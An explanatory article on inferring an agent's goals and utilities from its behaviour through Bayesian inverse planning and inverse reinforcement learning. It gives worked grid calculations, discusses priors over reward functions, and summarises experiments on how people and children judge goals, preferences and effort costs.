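# Inferring an Agent's Utilities from Its Behaviour When Its Goals Are Unknown

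## The inference problem and its three ingredients

Inferring utilities from behaviour is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the observer sees its actions but cannot observe its aims directly. Cognitive scientists study the problem to explain how people understand one another, and machine-learning researchers study it so that programs can learn tasks from demonstrations. The standard method is to list the things the agent might want, then use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate how probable each is given the observed actions.

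*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) opens with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns round and runs back the way she came. She may have noticed that she was going the wrong way, remembered something she left behind, or seen someone she wants to avoid. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) adds that she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or may be taking an erratic route to the place she was heading for all along. Her movements fit all of these explanations, but some are more common than others, and some make a sudden run more likely. An observer can therefore assign probabilities to the things she might want, but can't be certain which of them she wants.

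### States, rewards and Q-values

The agent acts in an environment whose state at each moment might include the positions of the woman, the letterbox and the other pedestrians. A trajectory is the observed sequence of states the agent passes through and actions it takes. A goal is a condition the agent is trying to bring about in a given episode, such as reaching the letterbox.

A utility function can express how much effort the letterbox is worth and what the woman would give up to get there, which a goal alone cannot. It assigns numbers to outcomes or whole trajectories, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. A goal is the special case that rewards one condition. Most of the technical work uses a reward function, which gives utility step by step, so that the total utility is the sum of the rewards. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses a very general version, in which the reward at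 each step can depend on everything that has happened so far. At the other extreme, *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses reward functions determined by the goal alone, so finding the goal and finding the reward function are the same task.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Baker and colleagues used golf as an example in 2009. The state holds the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, the transition probabilities describe where the ball may land, and each shot has a reward of −1.

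A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An agent that follows a policy from state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on collects

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and the best policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. Write V\*(s) for that largest expected value, starting from state s. The Q-value of an action is then the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In the notation of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where rewards depend on the state alone, it is

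Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′).

A walker is three steps from a door and receives a reward of −1 every turn until it arrives, with no discounting. A step towards the door has a Q-value of −3, standing still for one turn has −4, and a step away has −5, because the walker then needs four more steps to reach the door. If the goal were at the other end of the corridor, the ranking of the two directions would reverse, so a step in either direction is evidence of where the walker wants to go.

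The observer sees an agent's behaviour and tries to infer its reward function. This is the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy.

### Bayes' rule and the decision model

Write θ for a candidate utility function. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) · P(trajectory | θ).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the candidate's probability after the observer has taken the behaviour into account. P(θ) is the prior, the candidate's probability beforehand, and P(trajectory | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

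Suppose an observer on the woman's street considers only two explanations: she has forgotten her bag, or she has met someone or something worth fleeing. Beforehand, the observer thinks the forgotten bag is nine times as probable. Suppose too that someone fleeing is three times as likely to turn and run as someone who has forgotten a bag. Seeing her turn and run then lowers the odds in favour of the bag from 9:1 to 3:1. The probability of flight rises from 10% to 25%, but the bag remains the better guess at 75%.

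That factor of three has to come from somewhere. In the formal method it comes from a decision model, the assumed rule that turns a utility function into probabilities of actions. A typical rule makes an action more probable the higher its Q-value, while leaving some room for mistakes. The observer applies the rule at each step and multiplies:

P(trajectory | θ) ∝ Π_t P(aₜ | sₜ, θ).

The full probability of the trajectory also includes the probability of each move from state to state. These probabilities are the same whatever the agent wants, so they cancel when the observer compares candidates, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, an observer may learn a good deal about a golfer's aims from the choice of club, but nothing from the golfer's bad luck with the wind.

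Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the probabilities step by step by assuming that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that in a given state the agent always takes each action with the same probability, whatever came before. If the state records only the position of the woman on the street, she passes the same spot twice and moves in opposite directions, which no stationary, error-free policy can produce. The observer then has to attribute the turn to error, let her goal change halfway, or add information to the state, such as whether she has posted the letter yet.

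### A model of the agent's situation

Besides a prior and a decision model, the observer needs a model of the situation in which the agent is choosing. Q-values depend on what the agent's actions lead to, so the same path can be evidence for different goals in different surroundings.

One experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2009 isolates the effect. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C, and rated how likely each was to be its goal. In two of the displays, the dot took the same route around the end of a wall. When the wall was solid, this was essentially the shortest route to both A and B, and the viewers rated the two about equally until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, they gave B a markedly lower probability while the dot was still going around it. A dot heading for B would have gone through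 the gap, and the viewers could reason from the path it did not take only because they could see that path.

The agent's beliefs also matter, because it chooses among the options it knows about. *POPKI* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses animated scenes in which a block with eyes repeatedly approaches one of two objects. If the block could see both objects, its choices are strong evidence of a preference. If an opaque barrier hid one of them from the start, the same choices are almost no evidence of a preference, because the block was going to the only object it knew about.

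The 2009 maze models avoid this complication by assuming that the agent sees everything and has true beliefs. When that assumption may be wrong, the observer can infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this with a joint posterior over the agent's goal and its beliefs at each moment, so a detour may be evidence of an unusual goal or of a mistake about the layout.

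### Two uses of marginalising

When there are several unknowns, the observer has to decide which to infer and how to handle the rest. The observer usually marginalises over the rest, which means summing over their possible values, weighted by probability, instead of settling on one value. Marginalising serves two different purposes in the literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the goal of the present episode is what the observer wants to know. The posterior over goals then answers the question directly, and the sum comes in only when the observer predicts what the agent will do next:

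P(next actions | trajectory) = Σ_g P(next actions | g) P(g | trajectory).

In the example of the woman, the observer gives a 75% probability to a forgotten bag and 25% to flight. There might be an 80% chance that she stops at a café if she left her bag there, and a 10% chance if she is running from someone. The overall probability that she stops there is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 63%. An observer who assumed the more likely explanation was true would predict 80% and be too confident.

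In other cases the observer cares about something more lasting. Baker and colleagues distinguish general preferences, which hold across situations, from the goals that an agent forms in each situation. Let θ now stand for the lasting part, such as how much someone likes crackers and cookies and how much they dislike walking. The goal g of any one episode is a by-product of θ and the circumstances, and the observer sums it out:

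P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) Σ_g P(g | θ) P(trajectory | g, θ).

Here P(g | θ) is the probability that an agent with preferences θ would adopt goal g in its present surroundings. With several episodes, the observer computes one such sum for each episode and multiplies the sums, because the goal may change between episodes while θ stays the same.

Even young children seem to distinguish goals from preferences. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, describe an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, although a simple count of its choices gives a tie. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose crackers are worth 5, cookies are worth 4, and each step subtracts 1. Crackers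 win by 2 to 1 when both are three steps away, and cookies win by 3 to 2 when they are one step away and the crackers are still three. The same θ explains both choices, although the goal differed.

There the children saw which snack the puppet took, so there was little left to sum over. The sum matters more when the episode breaks off early. For example, suppose an observer sees only a puppet's first few steps, which have a probability of 0.6 if it is going for crackers and 0.4 if it is going for cookies. A cracker-lover goes for crackers nine times in ten, a cookie-lover one time in ten, and the two types are equally common. The sum is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the cracker-lover and 0.42 for the cookie-lover, so the observer should be 58% confident that the puppet is a cracker-lover. An observer who first decided that the goal was crackers, and then treated that as fact, would be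 90% confident.

An observer may need to sum over unknowns besides the agent's goals. To infer the agent's rewards and costs, Chen and colleagues use a model that sums over the possibilities for what the agent saw and knew at each moment.

### Where the idea came from

The informal version comes from philosophy. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance and had defended since the early 1970s. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to desire, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics to predict behaviour, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as when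 we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial. Someone using the intentional stance reasons from desires to behaviour. Dennett offered rules of thumb for attributing desires, starting with obvious ones such as food and comfort, but no way of calculating how strongly a piece of behaviour favours one desire over another.

In engineering, Rudolf Kalman studied inverse optimal control in 1964, which asks what objective a given way of steering a system would be optimal for. Bajgar and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell introduced to machine learning in 1998, and note that the two communities have stayed somewhat separate. In Russell's definition, as Ramachandran and Amir report it, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, along with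 a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. The animated block shows why the definition includes sensory inputs.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy in an MDP is optimal, and derived three algorithms for extracting a reward function from behaviour. The set always includes unwanted functions, such as the one that gives zero reward everywhere, under which every policy is optimal (McGill University lecture, 2024).

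Bayesian versions followed within a few years, from groups with different purposes. Baker and colleagues (2005) wanted to model how human observers think, and argued that people attribute much more structured aims to one another than the reward functions in the machine-learning work. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) wanted a better algorithm that could use prior knowledge and tolerate a demonstrator's mistakes. Both groups multiplied a prior by a likelihood, which they derived from a decision model based on Q-values.

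### Why one utility function is not enough

Ramachandran and Amir used an MDP with four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, to argue for a whole distribution. In state s₁, action a₁ keeps the agent in s₁ with probability 0.4 and moves it to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. All other transitions are deterministic. The observer sees the agent take a₁ in every state and keep returning to s₁.

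A reward function with a high value at any one of s₁, s₂ or s₃ explains the behaviour. The agent may like s₁ itself, or it may go there because s₁ gives it a fair chance of reaching s₂ or s₃. Similarly, someone who goes to a bus stop every morning may like the stop itself, or may want to catch one of the two buses that leave from it.

An observer who picks the wrong function will hardly notice until the environment changes. Suppose someone builds a direct path to s₂. An agent that values s₂ will take it, and an agent that values s₁ or s₃ has no reason to. If the three candidate functions had equal prior probabilities and fit the behaviour equally well, each has a posterior probability of one third, so the observer should give the agent about a one in three chance of using the new path. An observer who had kept only the function that favours s₁ would be nearly certain that the agent will ignore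 the path.

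## A complete calculation on a small grid

An observer can work through the whole method by hand on a small grid. An agent starts at the square (0,0), where the first number counts squares to the east and the second counts squares to the north. Each turn, the agent moves one square east, north, west or south, which reduces its utility by 1, until it reaches its goal. The grid has no obstacles or edges.

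The observer considers three possible goals, A at (3,0), B at (0,3) and C at (3,3), and gives each a prior probability of one third. The agent then moves east, east and north.

### From distances to action probabilities

As with the walker and the door, the Q-value of a move is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with it. From (0,0), for an agent going to A, east has a Q-value of −3 and the other three moves have −5. For B, north has −3 and the other three have −5. For C, east and north both have −6, while west and south have −8.

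The decision model is the softmax rule, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)).

Here β is the rationality parameter, the number that says how reliably the agent picks better moves, and its value is 1 for now.

Every move on this grid takes the agent one step closer to a given goal or one step further away, so a bad move always costs 2 more than a good one. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, write their model in terms of this extra cost. They add the cost of the move to the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the new position, then subtract the minimum cost of reaching it from the old position. Here the result is 0 for a good move and 2 for a bad one. Using this extra cost gives the same probabilities as using the Q-values, because the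 subtracted amount is the same for every move and cancels.

With β = 1, a bad move is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as probable as a good one. If the goal lies in a straight line from the agent, one move is good. The agent makes it with probability 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²) ≈ 0.7112 and each of the three bad moves with probability 0.0963. If the goal lies diagonally, two moves are good. Each good move has probability 1 / (2 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.4404, and each bad move has probability 0.0596.

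These four numbers supply every likelihood in the example:

| Observed move | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | If the goal is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| East from (0,0) | 0.7112 | 0.0963 | 0.4404 |
| East from (1,0) | 0.7112 | 0.0596 | 0.4404 |
| North from (2,0) | 0.0963 | 0.4404 | 0.4404 |
| All three (unrounded product) | 0.04869 | 0.00253 | 0.08542 |

The entry for B is lower on the second move because B no longer lies straight ahead. From (1,0), an agent going to B has two good moves, west and north, so it is even less likely to go east than it was at the start.

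### Updating after each step

The priors are equal, so after the first move the observer divides the likelihoods by their sum, 1.248, to get posteriors of 0.57 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.35 for C.

This posterior becomes the prior for the second move. The observer multiplies 0.5700 by 0.7112 to get 0.4054 for A, 0.0771 by 0.0596 to get 0.0046 for B, and 0.3529 by 0.4404 to get 0.1554 for C. Dividing by the sum, 0.5654, gives 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27.

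For the third move, the products are 0.0690, 0.0036 and 0.1211, and their sum is 0.1937. The posterior is now 0.36 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.63 for C, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

| Probability of each goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After east | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| After east, east | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| After east, east, north | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

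Multiplying the one-third priors by the products in the last row of the likelihood table gives the same final answer, but updating after each step also shows how the observer's opinion changes.

### Why the third step reverses the ranking

Both moves east lie on a shortest route to A and on a shortest route to C. They favour A because an agent going to A has only one good move, while an agent going to C divides its choices between two. Each move east favours A over C by 0.7112 to 0.4404, or about 1.6 to 1. Together, the two moves favour A by about 2.6 to 1.

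The move north takes the agent towards C and away from A. An agent heading for A would have to come back south, wasting two steps. The move has probability 0.4404 if the goal is C and 0.0963 if it is A, which favours C by about 4.6 to 1. This outweighs A's earlier lead, leaving C ahead by about 1.75 to 1.

The move hardly affects the comparison between B and C, since north is equally probable under both. C remains about 34 times as probable as B. B's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 only because A's falls.

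People draw similar conclusions from an agent that goes further than it needs to. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game-show contestant, Alice, with a gold trophy two steps to her east, a silver one three steps to her south and a bronze one five steps to her south. Alice walks four steps south. Human participants strongly favoured the bronze trophy, because she had walked past the silver one. So did a Bayesian model that multiplies softmax probabilities as above. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

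The order of the moves also affects the posterior. An agent that goes east, north, east ends on the same square, (2,1), after the same number of steps, but the posterior for C is 0.72 instead of 0.63. Once the agent has turned north, A lies diagonally from it, so the last move east no longer favours A over C. An agent that wanted an onlooker to recognise C as its goal would therefore do better to turn early.

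*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of effect to make animations. Its program models a viewer who updates a posterior after every move, and searches for moves that lead the viewer to a chosen belief. For a plot twist, it searches for a sequence in which a robot seems to help another character in the first half and hinder it in the second.

### If the agent can change its mind

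So far the observer has assumed that the agent had one goal throughout. The agent might instead have set out for A and changed its mind. Yin and colleagues allow for this by moving some of each goal's probability to the other goals before each new observation.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of switching goals before each later move and is equally likely to switch to either of the other two. The final posterior is then 0.29 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.59 for C. B gains the most from the new assumption because an agent that has just switched to B has a good reason to go north, whereas one that had wanted B all along would have had to make two mistakes.

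In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, a dot that had passed up the gap in the wall sometimes turned towards B, and the viewers then changed their judgement of its goal from A to B. A model with a single fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, because the trip around the wall was such strong evidence against B. A model in which goals can change switched to B, as the viewers did. On the small grid, the reversal can be explained without assuming that goals change, because C was compatible with every move.

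### Predicting the fourth step

The agent is now at (2,1). If it is going to A, its good moves are east and south. For B they are west and north, and for C they are east and north. The observer averages the action probabilities over the three goals, weighted by the posterior from the fixed-goal calculation. For east this gives

0.356 × 0.440 + 0.018 × 0.060 + 0.625 × 0.440 ≈ 0.43.

| Next move | If A | If B | If C | Average |
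|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.43 |
| North | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.30 |
| South | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| West | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

South has a 20% chance, against only 6% if the observer had taken C for granted.

East is the most probable move, but it is equally likely under goals A and C, so it would not help the observer work out which of them the agent prefers. It would bring the agent to (3,1), with A directly to the south and C to the north. From there, a move north would raise the probability of C to 0.93, and a move south would raise the probability of A to 0.81. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states like this, where the agent's next move depends most on which candidate goal it has.

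### From the goal to a standing taste

The same walk is also evidence of the agent's lasting preferences. Suppose there are two types of agent, equally common. An A-lover chooses A, B and C as its goal with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A C-lover chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. These tastes replace the equal priors over goals, and the observer sums the goals out using the products from the likelihood table:

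A-lover: 0.8 × 0.04869 + 0.1 × 0.00253 + 0.1 × 0.08542 ≈ 0.0477

C-lover: 0.1 × 0.04869 + 0.1 × 0.00253 + 0.8 × 0.08542 ≈ 0.0735

Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 0.39 for the A-lover and 0.61 for the C-lover. If the observer had seen the agent arrive at C, the C-lover's posterior would have been 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89. The unfinished walk is much weaker evidence. The observer would need to see five such walks, each with a freshly chosen goal, to be as confident as after one known visit to C.

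Behaviour can come much closer to revealing the goal. The tutorial *Social cognition* describes Sally at a vending machine, where one button gives a bagel nine times in ten and the other gives a cookie nine times in ten. The observer starts with no idea how often she wants each. If she presses the cookie button three times, the probability that she will want a cookie next time is 0.78, compared with 0.80 if she had announced three times that she wanted a cookie. But if both buttons gave cookies nine times in ten, her presses would give no evidence of her taste.

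Known tastes can also help an observer infer the goal of the present trip. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians with fixed tastes who chose one of 24 destinations on each trip and took a nearly shortest path to it. One method they tested uses counts of a pedestrian's destinations on ten earlier trips as a prior, and multiplies it by a softmax-style likelihood for each step of the new trip. The counts alone picked the right destination 12.3% of the time. Even with good knowledge of the pedestrian's habits and of how pedestrians move, the method was right only 34.8% of the time after half of the path. Its accuracy rose to 67.7% after nine tenths of the path and 93.1% after the whole path.

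### A more reliable agent

Now suppose the observer assumes β = 3 and goes back to equal priors over the three goals. A bad move is then only e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025 times as probable as a good one. The same three moves give these posteriors:

| With β = 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After east | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| After east, east | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| After east, east, north | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

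Each move east now favours A over C by 2.0 to 1, only slightly more than the earlier 1.6 to 1. This ratio can never exceed 2 to 1, because even an agent that makes no mistakes has two equally good ways to begin a walk to C. The move north favoured C over A by 4.6 to 1 when β was 1, and now favours it by about 200 to 1, because an agent this reliable would almost never waste two steps.

The jump from 0.63 to 0.98 therefore comes from an assumption about the agent, not from any new behaviour. If the agent's true β is 1, the observer who assumed 3 is much too confident. Yin and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind with a simulated target whose reliability was 2, using a method with reliability set to 8. The method's predictions were overconfident, and its estimate of the goal swung back and forth from one step to the next.

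An observer can also treat β as unknown and infer it along with the goal. If the observer initially considers β = 1 and β = 3 equally likely, averaging the likelihoods over the two values gives C a posterior probability of 0.80.

The priors also affect the posterior. Ying and colleagues make a goal's prior inversely proportional to the effort needed to reach it, assuming that agents tend to pick goals close by. On the grid, A and B are three steps from the start and C is six, so their priors become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With β = 1, the posterior after all three moves is 0.52 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.45 for C, so A stays ahead despite the turn north. With β = 3, the evidence outweighs the prior, and C still reaches 0.96.

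## Choosing the candidate goals and the prior

On the small grid, the observer knew that the agent was going to A, B or C. Usually the observer has to choose the candidate goals and their prior probabilities before the agent moves. Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the candidates, so a goal that the observer has left out keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent does. Adding candidates takes more computation, and with enough of them the observer can find a goal to fit any movement, even an accidental one.

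### Short lists and state-by-state rewards

Research on goal recognition often starts from a fixed list of goals, each with a prior probability, as in the definition in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric*. A short list works well when the surroundings limit the agent's possible goals, as the three trophies do in Ying and colleagues' game show.

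Equal priors are the natural choice for an observer who knows nothing more. An observer might instead give nearby goals a higher prior, because an agent that weighs a goal's value against the effort of reaching it will pass over distant goals unless they are worth a lot. On the grid, however, this prior kept A ahead of C even after the agent had turned away from A.

Ramachandran and Amir give every state its own unknown reward, so a world with 100 states has 100 unknown numbers. These rewards can describe an agent that likes several places to different degrees, or one that wants to keep away from some of them, which a list of destinations cannot do. If nothing links the states, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards as independent and use the same prior for each.

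The simplest prior is uniform, making every reward between −R_max and R_max equally probable. It suits an observer who knows only the range. In many real problems, most states have rewards near zero, and Ramachandran and Amir then recommend a Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). The Gaussian prior penalises large rewards more heavily. If one reward function gives 2 to a single state, another gives 1 to each of two states, and both explain the behaviour equally well, the Gaussian prior with σ = 1 makes the second function 2.7 times as probable as the first, while the Laplace prior makes them equally probable. The Laplace prior is therefore the better choice for an observer who expects a few large rewards.

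Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The older algorithm therefore had an implicit prior.

For problems in which the agent is trying to reach a few goal states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with a density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max. The density peaks at both ends of the range, so a state's reward is probably either very low or very high. But it is also symmetric, so about half of all states would have high rewards. An observer who expects only a few goals needs a version weighted toward low rewards.

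Sometimes the observer knows that certain states should have similar rewards. In an adventure game, a character searches a dungeon for treasure, and the state records its position along with facts such as whether a door is locked. Once the character has the treasure, the door no longer matters, so two states that differ only in the door should be worth about the same. Ramachandran and Amir express this with an Ising prior, which they take from the physics of magnets:

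P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − h Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and h shifts all the rewards up or down. When J is negative, the prior is higher if neighbours have rewards of the same sign. In simulated adventure games, this prior gave more accurate reward functions than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

A wrong prior doesn't necessarily ruin the result. In another test, on MDPs with up to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but used a uniform prior for the inference. Their method still recovered the rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

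An observer can also reduce the number of unknowns by describing each state with a few features, such as how close it is to food, and inferring one weight per feature. People seem to do something similar. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants faced virtual predators and worked out from each predator's movements how much weight it gave to different features of the environment. Unlike a reward attached to a particular square, such weights carry over to a new map.

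### Short descriptions

If the candidate goals are descriptions of any length, in words or computer code, there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have the same positive probability. A common solution is to give a description of L bits a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves the probability.

For example, "go to the letterbox" might take 10 bits to describe, and "go to the letterbox, but on Tuesdays go to the bakery" might take 20. The second goal's prior probability is then about 1,000 times lower, but it isn't zero, so seeing the agent go to the bakery on enough Tuesdays will make it the more probable goal.

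The length of a goal's description depends on the observer's language. An observer whose language has a single word for a goal gives that goal a higher prior than an observer who needs several words to describe it. This difference matters most when the observers have seen little of the agent's behaviour.

### Changing goals and subgoals

The woman who turned round in the street may have changed her mind or finished an errand. A list of final destinations can't represent either possibility. In 2009, Baker and colleagues compared three models that use the same softmax decision rule but different priors over goals.

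The fixed-goal model (M1) assumes that the agent pursues one destination until it gets there, so it has to treat every detour as a mistake. The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability γ that the agent changes its goal after a move. In an early version, from *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an agent with k possible goals keeps its present goal with probability 1 − γ and switches to each of the others with probability γ/(k − 1). In the subgoal model (M3), there is a probability κ that the agent must pass through a particular square on the way to its final goal, and each square is equally likely to be the required one.

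Baker and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, the last-movement heuristic (H), which assumes the agent is heading for whatever it just moved towards. This amounts to a changing-goal model in which the agent picks a new goal at random after every move, so its earlier moves carry no information about its present goal.

All three experiments in the 2009 paper used animated aliens in simple mazes:

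- **Judging the current goal.** This is the maze experiment with 16 viewers described earlier. It had 99 displays, which varied the alien's path, the position of C and whether the wall had a gap. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived.
- **Judging an earlier goal.** Sixteen people watched a longer path, then saw a mark at an earlier point on it. They rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. There were 95 displays.
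- **Predicting a new route.** Twenty-three people watched an alien walk to the only marked goal, up to four times and from different starting points. After each walk they rated two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal. The eight conditions varied whether the walks were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far the possible subgoal was from the goal.

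The table gives the average correlation between each model and people's ratings, with cross-validation to avoid rewarding a model for extra parameters.

| Task | Fixed goal (M1) | Changing goal (M2) | Subgoal (M3) | Last movement (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| New route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The models agreed on most displays of the first task, which is why the last-movement heuristic did so well. The heuristic failed when the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest moves fitted A and B equally. People remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability. The fixed-goal model got these displays right but failed, as described earlier, when the alien later turned towards B. Its best-fitting β was 0.5, compared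 with 2.0 for the changing-goal model, because it could explain detours only by assuming a very unreliable agent.

When people judged an earlier goal, their answers varied along the path. The fixed-goal and subgoal models each predict one answer for the whole path, so they fitted these judgments badly.

The changing-goal model lost its advantage when people had to predict a new route. It treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes at arbitrary points. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. People inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same square, and a larger detour made them more confident. They did not infer one when the path bent because of a wall, or when the walks had no square in common.

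The subgoal model reproduces this caution because it spreads its prior over many possible squares. Suppose there are 100 squares and κ = 0.5, so the simple goal has a prior of 0.5 and a subgoal at any one square has a prior of 0.005. Suppose also that a detour through a given square is ten times as probable if the agent meant to stop there. After one detour, the simple goal is still ten times as probable as the subgoal. After two, they are equally probable, and after three, the subgoal is ten times as probable.

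An observer can put a prior on the types of goal as well as on the goals themselves, and use the agent's behaviour to infer which type applies, instead of choosing between changing goals and subgoals in advance. For each model, Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of all the paths in an experiment, summing over the goals the model allows. The changing-goal model gave the highest probability for the first two tasks and the subgoal model for the third, and these are also the models that did best in the table. It is less certain how well this describes people outside the laboratory, because the participants all came from MIT's subject pool and the experimenters had told them that the aliens were intelligent.

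### Standing rewards and costs

The maze models assume that every agent dislikes walking to the same known degree. The naïve utility calculus of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues drops this assumption. It takes the utility of an action to be the reward of its outcome minus the cost of the action, U = R − C, and treats both as unknown:

P(R, C | actions) ∝ P(R, C) · P(actions | R, C).

The observer has to infer the agent's preferences and its dislike of effort together, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Someone who eats a nearby apple and leaves a banana on the far side of the room may like the two fruits equally. They may also prefer bananas, but not enough to cross the room.

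Suppose the apple is one step away and the banana five. A banana-lover values a banana at 4 and an apple at 2, and an indifferent person values both at 3. An energetic person pays 0.25 per step and a lazy one pays 1. All four combinations are equally likely beforehand, and the person chooses between the fruits by the softmax rule with β = 1. The probability of choosing the banana is then:

| | Energetic | Lazy |
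|---|---|---|
| Banana-lover | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Indifferent | 0.27 | 0.02 |

If the person fetches the banana, the probability that they are a banana-lover rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability that they are lazy falls from 50% to 12%. Taking the apple is weaker evidence, since three of the four types would usually do that. It lowers the first probability to 40% and raises the second to 65%.

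Suppose the observer sees only the first few steps, so the goal of the episode stays hidden. These steps have a probability of 0.9 if the person is going for the banana and 0.2 if they are going for the apple. For an energetic banana-lover, summing over the two goals as before gives the steps a probability of 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71. After doing the same for the other three types, the observer assigns a 62% probability to the person being a banana-lover and 31% to the person being lazy. Both figures moved in the same direction as when the person fetched the banana, but not as far.

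Further episodes help separate rewards from costs, especially if the distances change. Suppose the person first takes the nearby apple, and later takes a banana when both fruits are one step away. In the second episode the costs are equal, so the choice depends only on taste. After both episodes, the most probable type is a lazy banana-lover, at 42%, up from 25% at the start.

The children who inferred a puppet's taste for crackers had to allow for distance in the same way. In 2015, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a quantitative model of this reasoning by asking people to judge the costs and rewards of agents moving through complex scenes. The model matched their judgements better than models that infer only a goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*, a later paper by Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum, extends the model to scenes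 with several objects and episodes by distinguishing an agent's desires, goals and intentions.

Infants may reason this way too. Liu and colleagues found that ten-month-olds infer which object an agent prefers from how much effort it will make to reach each one. *AGENT* (2021), a set of tests for machines, builds on this finding. Its videos show an agent going for each of two objects in two physical situations, and a machine has to combine this evidence to work out which object the agent prefers.

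### Too many goals to list

In some settings the observer knows what kind of goal the agent has but must consider hundreds of candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word unknown to the observer. With nine to eleven blocks, there were 145 to 807 possible words.

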